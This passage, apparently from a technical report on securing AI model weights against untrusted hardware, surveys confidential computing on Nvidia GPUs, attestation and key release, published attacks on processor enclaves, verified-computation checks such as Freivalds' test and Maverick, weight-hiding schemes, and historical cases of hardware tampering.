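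An attacker who controls the host can falsify the result of any weight check that runs there. Running the check on a separate chip helps, but that chip still has to get the weights from the accelerator. An accelerator with malicious firmware could supply the correct weights for the check and use different ones in its calculations, much as the hostile drive returned a genuine program when someone looked at it again. Memory checks are therefore most useful when the accelerator can be trusted and the attacker controls another part of the server.

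## Does confidential computing remove the need to trust the hardware?

Confidential computing protects a workload from the people who run the server, including an administrator with full control of the host's operating system. The processor and the accelerator enforce this protection, so the owner of the weights has fewer things to trust but must trust those chips completely.

### A hostile host and an honest GPU

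The basic unit of confidential computing is the confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key that the hypervisor doesn't have. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and start-up firmware. The attacker may also alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, or move the GPU to a different virtual machine. Nvidia treats the GPU itself as trusted once it has passed attestation. This reverses the threat model of the 2024 drive study, in which the drive was the potential attacker and the host was trusted.

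Drives and network cards remain untrusted. They cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a shared area, and the virtual machine encrypts it before putting it there. This is similar to how Wertenbroek and Dassatti recommend treating drives, but the operator is also untrusted. The GPU is the exception because it needs readable weights.

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators with built-in protection. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the host passes on data that it can't read. In the other, a protected environment on the processor decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the accelerator. Nvidia's system follows the second design and requires a confidential virtual machine on the processor. The weights are therefore readable on both the processor and the accelerator, and both have to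 be secure.

### Proving which chip and firmware are present

Before it sends anything secret to a GPU, the virtual machine needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. On an H100, attestation works as follows:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then combines its secret with measurements (hashes) of the firmware to make a signing key.
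3. A program in the virtual machine, called the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates that leads to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
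5. The verifier downloads the expected values from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report. If any value is wrong, the GPU fails.

The second step ties the GPU's signature to its firmware:

attestation key = derive(secret in the chip, firmware measurements)

Changing the measured firmware changes the key, so altered firmware can't simply reuse the old one.

The processor produces a similar report for the virtual machine by measuring the software image when the machine starts and signing the result. The owner of the weights needs both reports, because a genuine GPU is little help if the software feeding it is malicious.

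### Releasing the decryption key

The weights are still encrypted at this point. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a separate key server holds the decryption key. The program in the protected environment opens an encrypted connection to this server and sends its attestation report, which includes a public key that the program has just generated. The server checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends it back. The host carries these messages but can't read the reply.

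This arrangement is only as secure as the key server. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a chip. The developer can instead run the key server on its own machine, which removes that risk, but it must then store keys safely and check attestation reports correctly. The key server can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it, but this is difficult to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

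The developer also has to keep the policy up to date. If the policy still accepts an old version of the protected program with a known flaw, an attacker could start that version, pass attestation and get the key. The policy must also reject programs running in debug mode, which lets the host inspect them. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to load.

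A correct hash is useful only if someone knows what the measured program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to inspect the program's source code, and they recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles it separately and should get an identical program. If the results match, nobody has secretly added a function during compilation that leaks the weights.

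### The encrypted link to the GPU

Data travels between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, where a hostile host could read or change it. The driver in the virtual machine and a management processor in the GPU therefore agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different tasks and directions, 44 in all on an H100.

To send weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region that covers most of its own memory. Each message uses a new counter value, so the GPU would reject a copy of an earlier message.

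A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, describes a test that read every register address the host could try. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has published no documentation showing whether those values matter.

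The overhead comes mainly from moving data, since every transfer needs encryption in software and an extra copy. Once the weights are on the GPU, they are unencrypted and the GPU multiplies them as usual. A server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks should therefore slow down less than one that constantly moves data between main memory and the GPU. The overhead is large enough that several research groups have worked on reducing it.

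A frontier model needs several GPUs, which makes the speed problem harder. Nvidia's first software for the H100 allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. A later mode allows several but encrypts only their PCIe traffic. The direct links between GPUs stay unencrypted for performance reasons, so anyone able to tap them could read what the GPUs exchange. Nvidia was expected to add encryption for these links with its newer Blackwell generation.

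### SPDM, IDE and TDISP

Three standards could replace the staging buffer with a faster arrangement. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a device prove its identity and agree on keys. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects traffic on the PCIe link. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine.

The table shows the position in early 2026, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it.

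| Standard | Support | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | In use on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Mostly a short delay at the start of a session |
| IDE | Part of Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO. Linux gained initial support in version 6.19. Nvidia's driver did not yet use it on Hopper or Blackwell | Should remove the software encryption needed for a staging buffer |
| TDISP | Part of the same Intel and AMD designs. Nvidia planned support with Blackwell, and Linux developers planned further work | Should remove the extra copy, because the device can reach private memory directly |

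TDISP works only if the processor, GPU, driver and operating system all support it, so a buyer who wants it should check all four.

TDISP also requires more trust in the GPU. With a staging buffer, the GPU can't reach the virtual machine's private memory, but TDISP lets a GPU that has passed attestation read and write that memory by DMA. The IOMMU still blocks other devices. A malicious GPU that passed attestation would have some of the access that the hostile drive used in 2024, so the direct access that speeds up transfers would also make an attestation mistake more serious.

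### What Nvidia leaves out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a typical deployment, in which a company runs another company's model on servers that may belong to a third party. It lists the parties and what each has to be trusted to do.

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Choosing the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
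| Customer who owns the data | Deciding which data enters the service and what it may keep | Readable weights or keys |
| Platform operator | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Correct protection, measurements and updates | The model's keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, access controls and logging | Readable weights or keys |
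| Key-release authority | Applying the key policy correctly and keeping records | Control of the host or virtual machine by default |
| End user | Sending permitted inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

If this works as intended, an administrator can't read the weights from the virtual machine's memory, and a thief who copies the drive gets only encrypted data. These are substantial benefits for a developer running its model in someone else's data centre.

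The protection doesn't cover a malicious software image from the model provider, a vulnerable program inside the virtual machine, an application that records private data in its logs, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect evidence such as timing.

Confidential computing does not protect availability, which is part of the host's fifth assumption, because the operator can still turn the server off or refuse to start the virtual machine.

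*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* includes in its threat model attackers who tap PCIe or unplug a GPU, but excludes those who open the chip package to probe the memory inside. Such probing is difficult and could easily destroy the GPU. Tapping a server's main memory has turned out to be much easier.

### What outsiders could establish about Nvidia's design

Nvidia has published overviews of its system and the source code of some drivers, but most of the firmware and much of the software are closed source. The IBM and Ohio State researchers, who released their study in July 2025, had to reconstruct the design from patents, talks, forum posts and tests on an H100.

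The researchers identified the GPU's main security processors, traced most of the start-up process, and listed the keys, but some basic facts remained uncertain. For example, Nvidia employees said in a talk that one processor in the GPU handles attestation, while the company's patents assign it to another. The researchers thought the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted chip, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm.

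They found six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the management processor | Contents encrypted, but a host could see when commands ran and possibly change their order, repeat them or leave them out |
| Memory transfers through the management processor | Contents protected, but timing could reveal the size of large transfers |
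| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, with a small leak about when faults occurred |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Most data protected, but some control information exposed |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, and the signal that erasing had finished was unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on GPUs | Protection could not be confirmed because key software is closed |

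None of these findings exposed weights. Most concern information about the workload rather than the data it processes. The researchers recommended encrypting the exposed fields and making timing less revealing, and they reported all the findings to Nvidia.

The last row matters most for model weights because CUDA carries them. The researchers saw CUDA software obtain encryption keys and call standard encryption functions, which is consistent with Nvidia's description, but they could only infer how it protected each transfer. Their results are moderately reassuring about the parts they could inspect, but customers still have to trust Nvidia that CUDA protects the weights during transfers.

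### Drivers that now face a hostile host

A confidential virtual machine still needs drivers for the virtual devices that the hypervisor normally provides, such as a software version of a network card. Programmers wrote many of these drivers when the hypervisor was trusted, so they had little reason to make the drivers reject unexpected input.

*VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) tested how Linux drivers handle hostile input from devices. The researchers ran the drivers inside an ordinary program and fuzzed them, which means they fed them large amounts of altered device data and watched for memory errors. Their tool made an average of 570 attempts a second, about 2,700 times the speed of existing methods.

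Researchers tested 22 drivers and found 50 bugs in 20 of them. They also demonstrated three attacks in which a malicious hypervisor corrupted the memory of a protected virtual machine or ran its own code inside it. They used SEV-ES, an older AMD technology, but the attacks would in theory also work on SEV-SNP and TDX, because encrypting memory does not fix bugs in the drivers inside the virtual machine.

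Unlike a hostile drive, a malicious hypervisor can pause the virtual machine at any moment and observe how it responds, which makes driver faults easier to exploit. The study supports the main lesson of the NVMe research and extends it to devices that exist only in software.

Linux has improved since then. Hetzelt and colleagues began several sets of patches to the code that handles virtual devices, and version 6.19 added initial support for authenticating PCIe devices and encrypting their links. But authentication only confirms a device's identity, and doesn't make its driver better at handling hostile input. Under the threat model Linux adopted in May 2026, kernel developers still treat most faults caused by a misbehaving device as ordinary bugs. Anyone building a confidential virtual machine should probably include as few drivers as possible and check that each one is designed to withstand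 hostile input.

*GPUBreach* exploited missing checks in the Nvidia driver, which also runs inside the virtual machine. The encrypted link makes it harder for the host to forge values from the GPU, but it wouldn't stop a compromised GPU from sending false values, because the GPU has the keys.

### Attacks on the processor's protection

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection that processors give confidential virtual machines. The table gives the most important recent results for this comparison.

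| Attack | Processors affected | Access required | Outcome | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory | Control of the operating system and brief physical access | Extracted secret keys, including attestation keys | AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel processors with TDX or Scalable SGX and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using DDR5 | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX | Intel and AMD took part in coordinated disclosure |
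| Mior, November 2026 | Shown on AMD's EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware, and a PCIe device | Read and changed protected memory, and forged attestation | AMD issued firmware and planned wider updates for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD processors, shown on EPYC server chips | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered processor state and a disk-encryption key | AMD issued microcode and planned wider updates for November |

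The TEE.fail attack uses a device between the processor and a memory module to observe encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000 to build, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller device, built from $159 in parts, that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The old data decrypts correctly, and the processor has no way to check its age. A counter can solve this problem for a drive, but the processor makers left out an equivalent check so that the protection could cover a server's large memory.

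On Intel TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory and then restored the data they had changed, so the victim showed no sign of the attack. They also made a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection blocks the first attack but not the forged attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The demonstrated results against AMD's SEV-SNP are less severe, and the attack forges attestation only on Intel.

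AMD had already stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it won't provide mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. The same reasoning would cover DDRop. This position is consistent with AMD's published documents, but it doesn't help a customer who bought the protection because they distrust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the server.

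Mior and Skyfall don't require tampering with the memory modules. *Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, interfered with how an AMD processor sets up memory protection during start-up. The processor's security component wrote part of a protection table to a graphics card that the attackers controlled, while the real table remained incomplete. The hypervisor could then read and change protected memory.

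In this attack, the processor accepted data from an untrusted graphics card as if it came from main memory, even though the product was meant to remove the need to trust peripherals. The card did not break into the host by itself, since the attackers already controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware.

The attack on protected memory succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks* (2026). The researchers modified the motherboard's firmware for their tests. This is hard to do, but AMD's threat model explicitly classes this firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand such an attack.

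*SKYFALL* describes a side channel through which a malicious hypervisor can recover some of the data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google obtained a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine that they had modified to make the key easier to capture. A real attacker would need another way to find the right moment to capture it.

*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in the software for TDX, Intel's confidential computing technology. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

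### What a broken processor does to a sound GPU

None of the attacks in the table broke an Nvidia GPU, but a GPU can't protect weights that leak from the processor. The confidential virtual machine has the readable weights before it sends them to the GPU, the keys to the encrypted link, and permission to configure the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that any compromise of the virtual machine "effectively undermines the integrity" of the GPU's protection.

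Forged attestation causes a different failure. The key server relies on the processor's report to decide whether the virtual machine is running approved software. If the report is forged, the server may give the decryption key to an attacker's virtual machine, even if the GPU is genuine and passes all of its own checks. SecurityWeek reports that attestation keys extracted with TEE.fail can be used to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which suggests that relying on the processor's report is a practical problem.

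A design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights would avoid much of this risk, because the host's processor would never hold the key. But it would require even more trust in the accelerator.

With Nvidia's current design, the owner of the weights should refuse to release keys to servers with known faults. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a notice about an earlier flaw found by members of the Mior team, lists the security version that attestation should show on a patched server. A key server can require at least that version. This gives the customer a way to make the operator install updates, which is a good reason to use attestation even though it has failed in some cases.

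Confidential computing won't help against physical attacks that the manufacturer doesn't plan to fix, so the owner has to rely on locked racks, supervised maintenance and checks for added hardware. A developer with its own data centre can arrange this, but a cloud customer has to trust the provider to do it, even though confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust the provider.

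### A genuine chip can still be malicious

Attestation works well against several threats to an accelerator. An imitation GPU doesn't have a key that Nvidia certified, so it should fail attestation. Attestation should also catch an operator who installs altered firmware, because the firmware would have the wrong signature or measurements.

But everything the GPU's attestation is checked against comes from Nvidia. The company issues the GPU's identity, runs the service that reports revoked certificates, and publishes the expected measurements. As with measured boot, malicious firmware would pass if the vendor had approved it. The measurements also don't cover the circuits, so they couldn't reveal a malicious function in the silicon.

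Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attacks on a vendor's source code and tampering during delivery among the risks of confidential inference. Attestation might catch the tampering if it affected the component's key or measured firmware, but not malicious code that the vendor had unknowingly signed.

Reproducible builds reduce this risk for the program inside the virtual machine, but customers can't compile Nvidia's closed firmware for themselves.

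NVIDIA's table of trusted parties has no separate row for the makers of the processor and GPU, although every row depends on them. An accelerator that its maker designed to misbehave would be the closest equivalent of the hostile NVMe drive, and attestation would correctly identify it as genuine.

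## Can a model run on an accelerator that nobody trusts?

Encryption can keep weights secret from a drive, but an ordinary accelerator has to work on decrypted weights. Confidential computing protects those weights only if the accelerator itself is trustworthy. The alternative is to run the model on an untrusted chip and limit the harm the chip can do.

An untrusted accelerator could return wrong answers or leak the weights. These need separate defences, because an accelerator that multiplies perfectly could still leak every weight it holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity from confidentiality. Integrity includes the assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. Researchers have made much more progress on checking answers than on hiding weights.

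### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic, according to analyses cited in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). A host could check an accelerator by repeating every multiplication, but then it would not need the accelerator. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation.

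Suppose the host asks for the product of two matrices, A and B, and the accelerator returns C. The host picks a random vector r, which is a single column of numbers, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The host multiplies B by r, then A by the result, then C by r, so it never multiplies two full matrices. For n × n matrices, each of these steps takes n² multiplications, while the ordinary way of computing AB takes n³. With n = 10,000, one round of the check takes 300 million multiplications and the full product takes a trillion.

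The two sides always agree if C is correct, but they may also agree by chance if it is wrong. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The two sides agree only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, at least one row of D has a non-zero entry, which is multiplied by one of the numbers in r. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one value of this number makes the row's total zero. So if the host chooses each number in r to be 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

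The host can repeat the test with new random vectors. After 20 rounds, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing. The 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the number needed to compute the full product. The host needs fewer rounds if it chooses the numbers in r from a wider range. With a million possible values, one round is about as strong as 20 rounds with 0 and 1.

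The accelerator must not learn r before it returns C, because it could then prepare a wrong answer that passes the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that fixes the accelerator's answer before drawing the random vectors. The host must also run the check on trusted hardware.

In practice, the check takes longer than the number of multiplications suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed ten rounds of the check on several chips. When vectors were checked one at a time, the check took 3–12% as long as the multiplication, even for matrices with 16,384 rows or more, compared with about 0.2% expected from the multiplication count. For small matrices, it took longer than the multiplication. GPUs are much less efficient with single vectors than with large matrices, and combining the ten rounds made the check six to seven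 times faster on an Nvidia H100.

### Rounding errors and faulty chips

Freivalds' proof assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The chip rounds intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) cites this as the reason a model can give different outputs when someone runs the same prompt twice. Rounding also means A(Br) and Cr will rarely match exactly, even if the accelerator does the multiplication as instructed.

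One solution is to convert the weights and inputs to integers, which makes the arithmetic exact but loses some precision. The other is to accept small differences. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures the usual size of rounding errors on a particular device and sets a limit from that. In one example, the limit was 0.000606 and a corrupted product gave a difference of 0.00201, more than three times the limit.

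Any such limit lets a hostile accelerator introduce errors small enough to pass. A model already tolerates random errors of about this size, but it is less clear that it would tolerate errors an attacker had chosen.

These checks also help an operator who trusts the chip's maker. Google and Meta both reported in 2021 that some processors in their data centres returned wrong results without any error message. This fault, called silent data corruption, came from defects in the chips, not from attackers. The silent memory error in Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer tests had a similar effect.

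The host's fifth assumption, that a device does its work correctly, can therefore fail even on a chip that nobody has tampered with. A defect that affects one chip in thousands is a minor problem for someone with a single computer, but a company that trains a model on thousands of accelerators should expect to encounter it. A single failed check may not show whether a defect or an attack caused it, but either way the operator should stop using the chip until someone has examined it.

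### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) ran neural networks on an untrusted GPU. A trusted program inside SGX, a protected area of an Intel desktop processor, sent the matrix multiplications to the GPU, verified the results with Freivalds' check, and did the remaining steps itself. In one network, those steps were about 1.5% of the computation.

The trusted program converted all weights and inputs to integers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It checked each layer twice, using random numbers from a range of about a million. In a 50-layer network, the chance that the program would accept a wrong result from the GPU was less than 1 in 22 billion.

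Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as a network running entirely inside SGX. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as SGX, so an operator who wanted Slalom's checks still gave up more than half of the GPU's speed.

Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. Before an input x arrives, the trusted program picks a random mask m and computes Wm, where W is the layer's weight matrix. When x arrives, the program sends x + m to the GPU, which returns W(x + m). The program then subtracts Wm to get Wx. With this protection, Slalom was 4 to 11 times as fast as SGX. However, each mask is safe to use only once, and the trusted processor must multiply by W to prepare each new one. It therefore still does much of the work, although it can do that work in advance.

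The GPU receives the weights in readable form, and Tramèr and Boneh state that Slalom does not try to hide them. Slalom protects an operator from wrong answers and keeps a customer's photographs hidden from the GPU, but it doesn't protect the model's owner from theft. The networks were also tiny by current standards; VGG16, an image classifier, took up about 550 MB.

### Checking large language models

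A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator multiplies every weight matrix it uses by a single vector. That takes about as much work as one step of Freivalds' check, so a host that ran the check from scratch would save nothing. An operator who serves many users at once can partly avoid this, because the accelerator then multiplies the weights by many vectors together.

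Slalom precomputes the part of the check that involves the weights, using a secret random vector, and reuses the result. Each reuse slightly weakens the guarantee, and choosing a new secret means processing the entire model again.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to change the secret. The method encodes the weights once with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions, so checking a few random positions is enough to find it. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a desktop computer prepared new secrets in about 1.5 seconds, while the standard method took more than 7. The encoded copy takes up 256 GB, compared with 32 GB for the original weights.

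They also tested Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, on four Nvidia H200 GPUs in a distant data centre. A laptop with no separate graphics card checked each token before showing it to the user, at 7 to 15 tokens per second. The laptop reused its secrets, so it stored only 3.3 GB of data, compared with about 400 GB for the model's weights. Converting the model to integers changed its perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, by 0.2%.

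This is strong evidence that a weak but trusted computer can check a very large model. The network was usually the main limit, because the server had to send its intermediate results, which came to about 13.8 MB per token for Qwen3-32B. A host with accelerators in the same machine would have a much faster connection. *Maverick* is designed for models with public weights, but a developer checking its own accelerators already has the weights.

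Long texts create another difficulty because attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, produces intermediate results that grow with the square of the prompt's length. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a processor with Intel's TDX and an unprotected GPU. For outputs of 10,000 tokens, dividing the work as Slalom does was slower than running the whole model on the trusted processor, largely because moving data took so long.

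Their own system leaves most of the attention calculation on the GPU and has the processor check it. It produced the same outputs 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the processor alone, a real improvement but a small one for adding a GPU.

An operator can also rerun some of the work on trusted hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether the provider had secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, and it adds no overhead for the provider. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar approach in which inspectors choose random samples from records the operator has already committed to. Like random checks of weights in memory, sampling would probably miss rare errors,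 such as wrong answers to only a few questions.

### Proofs for people who may not see the weights

All of these checks require access to the weights, directly or through someone who has already processed them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an outside auditor can't run Freivalds' check on weights that the developer keeps secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

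Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called them infeasible at that size in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, can now prove a single token from Llama 4. The proof took 58.8 seconds to generate on an H100 and about 21 seconds to verify, so proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take more than eight hours.

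*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers and covers models with up to 70 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that work with the floating-point arithmetic and software that providers already use. A processor can check an 8 MB proof in about 10 milliseconds. In tests on five models, the rounding limits rejected no honest results among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication.

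A customer could use these proofs to confirm that a provider ran the advertised model, and a developer could use them to detect tampering. But zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights only from the person who checks the proof. The accelerator that runs the model still has them in readable form.

### Hiding the weights from the accelerator

Homomorphic encryption is the most direct way to keep weights secret from an accelerator. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. An accelerator could then hold encrypted weights, as a drive can. The owner would have to trust the encryption method and the computer that holds the key, but not the accelerator.

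The obstacle is speed. In Tramèr and Boneh's comparison, Gazelle, a 2018 system that uses homomorphic encryption, was at least 1,000 times slower than SGX, which was itself at least 50 times slower than a GPU. Newer systems are faster, but Merbaum and colleagues still say that calculations of this kind may take orders of magnitude more computing resources than ordinary ones.

*CipherGenome* (2026) applied homomorphic encryption to a genetics model with 15.1 billion parameters and ran it 3.5 times faster than the paper's own baseline. But the model's weights were public, and the encryption protected only the inputs. This could help a hospital keep a patient's genome private, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a frontier model's weights with a reasonable amount of computation. Hiding both the weights and the inputs would mean multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, which takes more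 computation.

Disguising the weights takes less computation. A trusted processor transforms them with a secret, gives the transformed weights to the GPU, and corrects the GPU's results. But someone may find a way to undo the disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke one such scheme, called ArrowCloak. Other schemes hide only the user's prompt. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), for example, the unprotected GPU holds the weights and receives masked inputs.

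MOSAIC, which Merbaum and colleagues compare with their own system, is the most promising attempt to hide a large model's weights from the GPUs that do most of the computation. Its security depends on two mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard and already use elsewhere. With one trusted GPU and three untrusted ones, it ran Qwen2.5-72B at about 1.8 tokens per second. *Maverick*, which checks the results but does not hide the weights, was 10 to 12 times as fast with only one untrusted GPU.

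MOSAIC also adds some noise to its outputs. It doesn't check the untrusted GPUs' results, so a hostile GPU could still give wrong answers. And it still needs a trusted GPU, which works for about 43 milliseconds on each token, so MOSAIC can reduce the number of accelerators an owner has to trust, but not to zero.

Another option is to split the model between accelerators from different makers, most simply by giving each maker's chips some of the layers. A hostile maker would then get only part of the model, but in readable form.

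Secret sharing gives stronger protection. For each weight w, one chip stores a random number s and the other stores w − s. Neither number reveals anything about the weight without the other. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* describes Otak, a system from 2020 that combines this kind of cryptography with protected hardware from different vendors, so that breaking one vendor's hardware doesn't expose the data. The owner must assume that the vendors don't cooperate and that no attacker breaks into all of them. The chips also have to exchange messages during the calculation, which could be very slow for a frontier model. Otak predates today's large language models, so its results are of little use for estimating how much this protection would slow one down.

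CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, is much closer to practical use but has a more modest aim, which they call "cost imposition, not secrecy". It leaves the weights readable and scatters them through accelerator memory so that a thief who copies the memory can't easily put them back in order. The software loads the layers in a random order and moves the pages that hold them, once or at intervals. It can also fill the PCIe connection with harmless traffic to slow copying.

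The researchers rebuilt 11 GB of a model in eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It did not measurably slow the model while it ran, but it added 9 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model.

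| Approach | What the owner still has to trust | Cost | Largest model in the tests described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption and the computer that holds the key | Potentially orders of magnitude more computing | 15.1 billion parameters, with public weights |
| MOSAIC | One GPU and two mathematical assumptions | About 1.8 tokens per second on four GPUs | 72 billion parameters |
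| Secret sharing between vendors | That the vendors don't cooperate and no attacker breaks into all of them | Extra computing and constant messages between chips | No large language model |
| CloakLM | The host, the accelerator and its firmware | Slower loading | 30 billion parameters |

CloakLM would not protect the weights from a hostile accelerator. Jain and colleagues trust the accelerators that run the model, including their firmware, and defend only against outsiders. The accelerator needs records of where each piece of the model is to run it, so malicious firmware could follow those records and copy the weights in the right order.

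## How likely is hostile hardware, and do security plans allow for it?

Defences against untrusted hardware slow systems down and cost money, so an operator needs some idea of how likely the threat is. Governments have tampered with drives, servers and network equipment in several well-documented cases. None of the cases below involved stealing or altering an AI model, so any estimate of the risk to AI data centres has to rely on attacks against other targets.

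### Proven cases

The Equation Group's reprogrammed hard disks are the clearest example of hostile drives outside a laboratory. Kaspersky's 2015 report covered more than a dozen drive brands but identified only a few victims. The group apparently saved this method for its most valuable targets.

A leaked catalogue of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools, published by *Der Spiegel* in 2013, described a similar implant. Its altered firmware replaced the first code that a computer loads from its hard disk. Wertenbroek and Dassatti's drive used the same kind of substitution against Linux more than ten years later. The catalogue suggests that the NSA had the implant, but it doesn't show how often anyone used it.

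The NSA also tampered with equipment in transit. In a 2010 internal document that journalists published in 2014, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants, and sent the equipment on to the buyers. The makers had shipped genuine products, so choosing a reputable brand would not have protected the buyers.

Attackers have altered management controllers too. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malicious firmware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The firmware wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. This case is more relevant to AI data centres than the others because AI servers also contain management controllers.

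Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is the best precedent for a hostile manufacturer. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company since 1970. Crypto AG sold weakened machines to more than 100 governments. Attestation would not have helped them, because the machines were genuine Crypto AG products.

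A state can also create a supplier for a single operation, to get altered hardware to a chosen buyer. In 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israeli intelligence had sold them through front companies. That operation was meant to injure people rather than obtain data.

### Allegations and laboratory results

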